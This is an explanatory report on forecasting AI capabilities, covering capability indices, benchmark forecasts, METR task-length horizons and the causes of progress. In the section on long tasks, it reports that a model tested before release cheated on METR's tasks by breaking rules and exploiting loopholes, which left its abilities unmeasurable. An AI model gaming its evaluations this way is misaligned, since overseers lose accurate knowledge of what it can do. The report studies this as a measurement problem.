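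Claude Mythos 5, announced on 9 June, provided a better test of whether the company had moved to a faster rate. Anthropic put it at 161.29, with a 95% range of 157.32 to 165.39, and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.91. The two announcements were 63 days apart, so each of the earlier slopes implies a forecast:

| Rate after Mythos Preview | Points a year | Forecast for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
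| Old trend | 13.6 | 161.3 |
| Later slope, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 163.9 |
| Later slope, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 170.5 |

Projecting from the new level at the old rate gives almost exactly the actual result. Some of that match is luck, because the range for Mythos 5 is 8 points wide, or about seven months of progress at the old rate. The range excludes the fastest of the three rates but not the middle one. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so scores from different system cards do not match exactly, though it says the shifts are well within the error ranges.

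Anthropic thought the old line had shifted up by the size of the Mythos Preview jump and then continued at the same slope. If each model had been speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old line than Mythos Preview was. METR tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

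The jump did reach customers with Mythos 5. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, on general sale the same day, 105 days after staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview. A forecast made in April by extending the old AECI line would therefore have been about right for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 but five or six points too low for Fable 5, at least on work that its safeguards do not block.

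The jump in capability inside Anthropic came from the Mythos models. Anthropic's next two products stayed on the old trend because they belonged to the Opus line, and the jump appeared in a commercial model when Anthropic sold one of the Mythos class.

The internal models in the August 2026 *Risk Report* fit the same pattern. thezvi estimated that Model 2's lead of about 1.5 points over Mythos 5 was worth roughly a month of progress. At the old slope, a gain of that size takes 40 days, and the report's coverage ended 36 days after the Mythos 5 announcement. Model 2 was therefore close to the shifted line if staff received it shortly before coverage ended, and a little above it if they had it earlier. thezvi suspected that the index understated Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic may have built it for internal work without giving it a full range of general skills. Model 2's larger gain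 on the test of how well it could substitute for researchers supports his suspicion, but this is only one test.

According to the same report, another internal model, Model 1, was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It is of little use for estimating the slope because it does not clearly advance the frontier, but it is a reminder that a laboratory can train a new model without making measurable progress.

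Later products give less direct evidence. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the public index in July, close to Fable 5's 162.5, so the Opus line had largely caught up with Fable 5 by then. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic judged that their ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends. However, a model could improve a good deal on the index without changing that judgement.

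### Whether internal tests exaggerate the jump

A laboratory runs its internal tests on each successive model, so it may gradually learn to train models that do well on them. An index built mostly from those tests would then rise faster than the models' general ability. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive jump. His result needs checking, because the converted score for Claude 3 Opus does not match its public score, though most of the others do.

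Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability tests it regularly tracks to avoid picking tests that suited the result, but acknowledged that this is also a selection.

However, a bias of the same size in every Claude score would raise the whole line without changing its slope or producing a jump. Internal tests could have created the jump only if they favoured Mythos Preview much more than both Opus 4.6 before it and Opus 4.7 after it. That could have happened if the company tailored its training to those tests only for the Mythos models, but ordinary familiarity with the tests would have raised Opus 4.7's score too.

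Public scores offer a partial check. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale, but it does have one for Fable 5:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher on the public index than Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. At that index's recent rate of 14 points a year, this is about four months of progress, while Mythos Preview beat its trend on the internal index by five months. The jump was real, though the internal tests may have exaggerated it somewhat. The one-month difference is well within the error ranges, and Fable 5's safeguards could explain some of it by lowering its score.

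The table also shows that the jump changed little for a customer willing to buy from any company. Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been available for almost seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the public frontier should have risen by 1.8 points in that time. So the jump that looked like acceleration inside Anthropic appears on the public index as Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and narrowly passing it.

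The trend for the whole industry is steadier than the trend for one company because several companies are close together, so when one falls behind its own trend, another usually sets the next record. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. The industry trend is also a safer basis for forecasting the best model that will be on sale, though not for forecasting what a particular company will sell.

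### A 13-month hindcast on the public index

The public index has a long enough history to try the method at the full forecast distance. Suppose that someone in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, had wanted to forecast the best commercial model of September 2026. The simplest method is to draw a line from an earlier model through GPT-5 and extend it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days after GPT-5, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. Using the scores in Epoch AI's table from shortly before that release, the forecast depends heavily on where the line starts:

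| Line starts at | ECI | Points a year up to GPT-5 | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 9.9 | 160.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 17.7 | 169.0 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 15.8 | 167.0 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 11.5 | 162.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 9.5 | 160.2 |

The line from o1-preview, released 329 days before GPT-5, predicts a gain of (150.0 − 135.8) × 392 / 329, or about 17 points, and its forecast is exactly right. The line from GPT-4 gives a forecast more than six points too low, which is about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

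The accurate result depends heavily on hindsight. The line from o1-preview fits well because progress sped up around September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In August 2025, a forecaster could have suspected that the faster rate would last but had only 11 months of evidence for it. Starting the line from GPT-4 would have been reasonable too, and would have covered more than two years.

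Fitting a line to every available record is a better method than drawing one through two models. Six reasoning models set records on the index between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5. A least-squares line through all six has a slope of 14.0 points a year and forecasts 165.4 for September 2026, which is 1.6 points too low, or about six weeks of progress. The forecast still depends on knowing when to start the line, but no longer on the score of one early model. Epoch AI, with another year of data, also reports a slope of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate hardly changed over the forecast period.

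Measurement error alone could have made the two-model line's forecast much worse. The 90% range for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and the forecast is 163 if the line starts at the top of that range and 171 if it starts at the bottom.

The error also depends on the date of the check, because the frontier rises in steps. On 2 August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra, the best commercial model in the table was still Fable 5 at 162.5. The line from o1-preview gave 165.6 for that day, about three points too high. A smooth line can therefore predict the frontier's average level well and still be wrong by several points just before or after a major release.

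The scores also change as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks. In another edition of the index, o1-preview scored 135.9 and GPT-4 scored 125.8. Using those scores, the slope from o1-preview is about 15.6 points a year and the two forecasts are 166.8 and 160.8, so this revision makes almost no difference. A larger problem is that both editions use results that did not exist in August 2025. Ho and colleagues were still writing up the method that October. A proper backtest would have to rebuild the index from the scores available at the time, as Anthropic did in its walk-forward test.

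### What the internal scores add

The hindcast used no internal information. It could still work because a steady lag and a steady shortfall do not affect the slope. If internal ability grows by r points a year, so that I(t) = I₀ + r·t, the relation between internal and commercial models becomes

C(t) = I₀ + r·(t − L) − S

Commercial models then follow a line with the same slope r, but r·L + S points lower. At 14 points a year, the four-month lag used earlier accounts for 4.7 points of that gap. Anyone can measure the lower line from public scores and extend it without knowing L, S or anything about internal models.

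An internal index becomes useful when the best internal model departs from the trend line, as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic's staff had more than three months' notice of the level customers would get with Fable 5, and readers of the system card had two months' notice. Both are much shorter than 12 to 18 months, so in a longer forecast the internal score mainly sets the starting level. For a Claude model due 15 months after Mythos Preview, the old slope adds 17 points. The forecaster has to decide whether to add them to the old line or to the level of Mythos Preview, which is 5.8 points higher. The wrong choice would cause as large an error as misjudging the release date by five months.

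## Forecasting benchmark scores and task length

A general index is of limited use to a customer choosing a model for programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

Customers also want to know things that no index measures, such as what share of their bug reports a model will fix unaided, or whether it can finish a job that takes an employee a day. A forecaster can try to predict the model's score on a benchmark that resembles the work, or the length of task it will be able to complete.

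### Predicting a score in one step or two

The simplest method goes straight from an input to a score. The input has to be something the forecaster can know about a future model in advance, usually its release date or the computing power that goes into training it. The forecaster fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and extends it:

score = σ(a·x + b)

Here x is the date or the computing power, σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index, and a and b set the steepness and position of the curve. A two-step method first predicts a general measure of ability, z, and then converts it into a score:

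z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

In an invented example, the best model of a year ago has a general score of 100 and solves 20% of a benchmark, while today's best has 110 and solves 50%. Extending the line by 15 months gives a general score of 122.5, which corresponds to 85% on the benchmark according to the curve. If the general score grows by 8 points a year instead of 10, the forecast falls only to 80%.

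Substituting the first formula into the second gives another S-shaped curve in x, so the extra step doesn't allow any new shape, but it does let the forecaster use more data. The line can be fitted to every leading model that has a general score, including models nobody has run on the benchmark, and the curve can be fitted to weaker models as well as leading ones. A laboratory can also skip the first step for models it already has, because it can measure their general ability directly.

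Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed that the second step can work well. They used the results of about 100 public models instead of training a series of small models of increasing size. A few numbers per model described most of the differences in benchmark scores, and families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability. Using simpler tests, they accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which are programs that use a model to take a series of actions towards a goal.

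This approach is less useful for a model that does not exist yet, because placing a new family on the general scale requires benchmark results from that family. A forecaster can instead extrapolate an existing family to more computing power, but that leaves out the training improvements that laboratories make between families.

### Six methods compared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked for a method that outsiders could use to forecast the best models. They compared six. Two went directly from release date or computing power to the score, and four went through one of these general measures:

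- The Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins, and rises more when it beats a highly rated opponent.
- PC-1, or the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, it accounted for about 80% of that variation.

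The backtest used 38 models that had both an Elo rating and results on six benchmarks, which covered following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and tested it on the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error for the leading models, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, in percentage points:

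| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step did not cut either column's error by roughly half, and it made the forecast much worse on one route. Forecasting from computing power through Elo produced the largest error of the six methods. Release date gave more accurate forecasts than computing power on both two-step routes, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. The computing-power figures covered only pretraining, so they did not reflect any gains from reinforcement learning.

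This is weak evidence about forecasts 12 to 18 months ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months and few of the 38 models were leaders when they came out. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence of how well the methods would work over longer periods.

The actual forecasts estimate a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. PC-1 had done slightly better than Elo, but many models lacked the benchmark results it requires, and developers had stopped disclosing the computing power behind most leading models. Almost all models had an Elo rating. However, a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast rating for 2026 describes how a model would have ranked among those of early 2025.

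### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, scored on a scale where 1 is the experts' baseline.

The score depends heavily on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions and decides how often it may retry. With a simple agent that could run commands and edit files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public agent built on the same model solved 62%. The researchers therefore made one forecast from their own tests of 17 models with the simple agent, and another that added the best published results:

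| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Date of strong performance (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks are for the best agents. With the simple agent, SWE-bench Verified would not reach 90% until January 2028. The range for RE-Bench is almost eight years wide, so its central date is of little use for planning.

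The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was fairly accurate. After 11 months it was six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest. The best result in January 2026 was still about the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A forecast of no progress beyond the 62% of early 2025 would have been 19 points too low.

The 54% forecast for simple agents was probably much too low. In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, already put the best score at 75%. The comparison is rough because companies choose their own set-ups for such results. The likely cause, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned about, is that they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became common.

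Faults in the benchmark make the smaller miss hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected everything a model wrote, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87%. The fitted curve assumed that 100% was possible. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores. A forecaster can't tell from the score alone how much each fault changed it.

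### Measuring ability by the length of a task

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the 50% time horizon, a measure that, unlike a benchmark score, has no fixed maximum. It is the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow attempt has limited influence. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task. People check the runs that look like cheating, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task of length t:

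p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/k).

When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve through those two points has k ≈ 0.81 and implies a success rate of about 94% on a five-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that needs dependable work, and here it is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

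An average success rate of 50% can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model might therefore always complete a customer's recurring two-hour job, or never complete it.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because the people it hires don't already know the project. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task, since a company could divide them among a thousand workers.

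### Extending the trend

If the horizon doubles every T days, then after n days it will be 2^(n/T) times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or roughly 207 days. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table shows what these rates imply:

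| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 6.3 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 18 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times |

If a model can do one-hour tasks today, its successor in 18 months would be able to do tasks of about 6 hours at the slowest growth rate and 71 hours at the fastest. The choice of rate affects the forecast more than any other choice.

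The public capability index supports the middle row. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. The rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so this result shows that the two trends are consistent but is not independent evidence. Forecasters can also use the rule in another two-step method, predicting the index from the date and then task length from the index.

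### A backtest from February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January 2026 table gives it a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale 346 days later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from the older model, the three rates would have predicted:

| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours |
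| 89 days | 14.8 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours |

Forecasting from the long-run trend gave a time horizon almost four times too short. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 12, doubling about every 97 days on average.

A forecaster could not have made the 89-day forecast, which looks best, in February 2025, because METR calculated the 89-day and 131-day rates partly from models released later that year. In its original paper, METR also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, so a forecaster using the figures available that spring would have predicted only 2.7 hours.

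According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original paper that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had data from only six models. Starting from 50 minutes, that range gives forecasts of 4.0 to 11.5 hours, so even the fastest rate would have slightly underestimated the result.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a similar mistake its author made a year later. When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for task length at about five hours, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author allowed for faster progress and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached half that median.

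On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the doubling times of 131 and 89 days come from before the fix, while the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 agrees with figures published after it. The slow forecast was almost two doublings too low, and a 20% cut is much smaller than one doubling, so the forecast was still well short after the correction. The trend hardly changed either. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's data up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023.

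### How far to trust the trend

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the times people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, if all the human times were wrong by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

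A factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. It would matter much more to a customer asking whether a model can do an eight-hour job than to one asking how many times longer next year's tasks will be. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

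Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

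This could make doubling times fitted to older models too short, because in 2023 and 2024 those models passed through the range where longer tasks were only slightly harder for them. It can't explain the backtest result, because the backtest starts at 60 minutes, above that range, and growth was still fast.

### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

In January 2026, METR's test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. A model that succeeds on most of the suite fails too few tasks for METR to estimate precisely how long a task it can complete. The estimates are imprecise even for weaker models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

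In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An 18-month forecast from a 12-hour starting point exceeds that limit at any of the three rates, so METR could not confirm it with its current tasks even if it were right.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reports:

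| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The first is about level with Opus 4.6, released in February, and below Claude Mythos Preview, so by that estimate Sol did not improve on the best model METR had already tested. The last is 24 times as long as the first, or more than four and a half doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is over 13 months of progress, so the scoring rule alone could change the estimate by as much as the whole forecast period.

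None of the three rules is clearly right for a customer. An agent that games its tests has not done the work, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding such attempts removes many of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model.

METR tried to extend its range in November with an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the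 designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning is easiest to use, and benchmarks are easiest to build, where a program can check the answer. The trend may therefore come from the kinds of work that improve fastest. A customer who wants to automate debugging has better reason to rely on the trend than one who wants help choosing research projects.

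### From test tasks to real work

Even in programming, a test task is tidier than most paid work. It has clear instructions and an automatic check, and doesn't require negotiating with a colleague or understanding ten years of old code. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

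Companies have begun to publish records of their own AI use. Naam uses these records to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people it hires, who are new to the project. An expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster, so a company's records show a shorter length for the same work. Accounting for this difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. A constant gap would make forecasts of task length too high without affecting the growth rate, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

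OpenAI's figures give mixed support to his argument. The technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | OpenAI's November update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

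METR's formula can convert these shares into rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. If the later figures describe October, it doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent rates but faster than its long-run rate. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but by this estimate, the length of work they do dependably increased little.

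That calculation extrapolates far from only two data points, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below both bands. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, because staff give better agents different work. If staff assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate progress.

The type of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run them. A single time horizon for "research work" would have misled both staff who monitor training and staff who write that code.

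A customer can avoid some of these problems by measuring the starting level on its own work and taking only the growth rate from public data. Suppose that today's best commercial model completes half of the customer's 30-minute tasks. In 15 months, the best model would complete half of the tasks that take 2.3 hours if task length doubles every 207 days, about 4 hours if it doubles every five months, as in OpenAI's records, or 5.6 hours if it doubles every 131 days. The customer would still have to check the 80% horizon separately, since it may grow much more slowly, judging by OpenAI's records.

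## What changes the rate of progress

Each of these forecasts extends a past growth rate, which works only while the causes of past progress continue. Progress has come from better training methods, more computing power, good research ideas and, more recently, laboratories' use of AI to do some of the research. Since 2023 each of these causes has changed in ways that no one could have predicted from a trend line.

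### A new training method in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted one line to the reasoning models that set records on its capability index and another to the non-reasoning models that did. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The reasoning line also started higher, at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, compared with 132.6 for the non-reasoning line. A forecaster who extended the non-reasoning line by 15 months from that day would have been 14 points too low.

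Progress had probably sped up before the first reasoning model came out. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting models and put the change in April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before that model's release. METR's task lengths also began to grow faster around February or March 2024, according to the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, and several models without built-in step-by-step reasoning were already on the faster trend.

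Part of the mismatch comes from how analysts fit the lines. Two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so the fit puts the change at an earlier date. Epoch AI's separate lines for the two kinds of model, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. They would cross there even if nothing happened that month.

Reasoning models probably did not cause the whole acceleration, because progress among non-reasoning models had sped up too. In Epoch AI's table, the best non-reasoning model scored 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 in February 2025. The slope of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year and a year with a gain of 11 points. The two earliest scores have error ranges 7 to 9 points wide, so the flat year may be partly noise.

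The new method also didn't speed up progress on everything. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

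Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training, which is all the training that follows. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Because post-training took up only about 1% of the total computing power, tripling it added only about 2%. A laboratory could triple it about four times before it used as much computing power as pretraining, so a forecaster inside the laboratory who had measured the effect in small runs had good reason to expect faster progress.

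The difficulty was timing, because a forecaster would have needed those results between March and September 2023 to predict o1-preview 12 to 18 months ahead. Epoch AI dates the techniques to around September 2024. OpenAI must have had them somewhat earlier, but a forecaster could not have inferred them from the scaling laws for pretraining. Assuming the four-month lag used earlier, OpenAI would have had o1-preview in May 2024. From that model, a forecaster could have learned how high the next product would score, but not that later products would improve faster.

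### Computing power

A forecaster who relied on training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the amount needed to continue that pattern at 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the capability index.

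Epoch AI attributes the decrease to the same post-training techniques, which gave equal performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustrative figures, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time. It was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, to release something soon.

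GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be a more than 50-fold increase over the same period, but the models from those runs were not clearly the best.

The final training run accounts for only part of a laboratory's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the training run for its main model shrank. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A shortage of chips therefore slows the search for better methods as well as the training of the next model.

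Post-training could not keep producing gains with little computing power. By one estimate, the computing power it uses grows tenfold every four months. At that rate it goes from 1% of the amount used in pretraining to 100% in eight months, and every further increase then takes a large amount of computing power. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this growth to end within about a year and laboratories to return to larger training runs. The public frontier nevertheless kept rising by about 14 points a year until September 2026. The index can't show whether the gains from post-training lasted longer than expected or something else replaced them.

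Larger training runs depend on chips and electricity arriving on time. If a laboratory plans to increase its computing power fivefold in a year, a data centre that opens three months late leaves it with a third less than planned. For the hypothetical laboratory whose benchmark score was forecast from its training loss, this would lower the score from 50% to 46%. The effect on one model is modest, but a persistent shortage would also delay experiments and later models.

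The best recent evidence on supply comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR saw no major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

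A pause in training has a simpler effect, because it removes months of progress from the forecast. At 14 points a year, 11 months of internal progress add 12.8 points. If the laboratory stops for two of those months, it gains 10.5 points, or slightly more if its staff continue with small experiments. The trend since 2024 is little help in estimating how likely a long pause is. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A forecaster has to judge separately whether that support will lead to a pause.

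### Human research ideas

In April 2026, Anthropic said that the jump to Claude Mythos Preview came from research advances made by people. Those involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

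The forecast depends on what caused the jump. If Mythos Preview was better mainly because it was larger, as thezvi suggested, repeating the jump would require another large increase in size. A research idea might also improve smaller, cheaper models. The next product, Claude Opus 4.7, stayed on the old trend. That fits the size explanation, but it would also fit a research idea that Anthropic had not yet had time to apply to the Opus line.

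Outsiders can't settle this, and METR's longer investigation helped only a little. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

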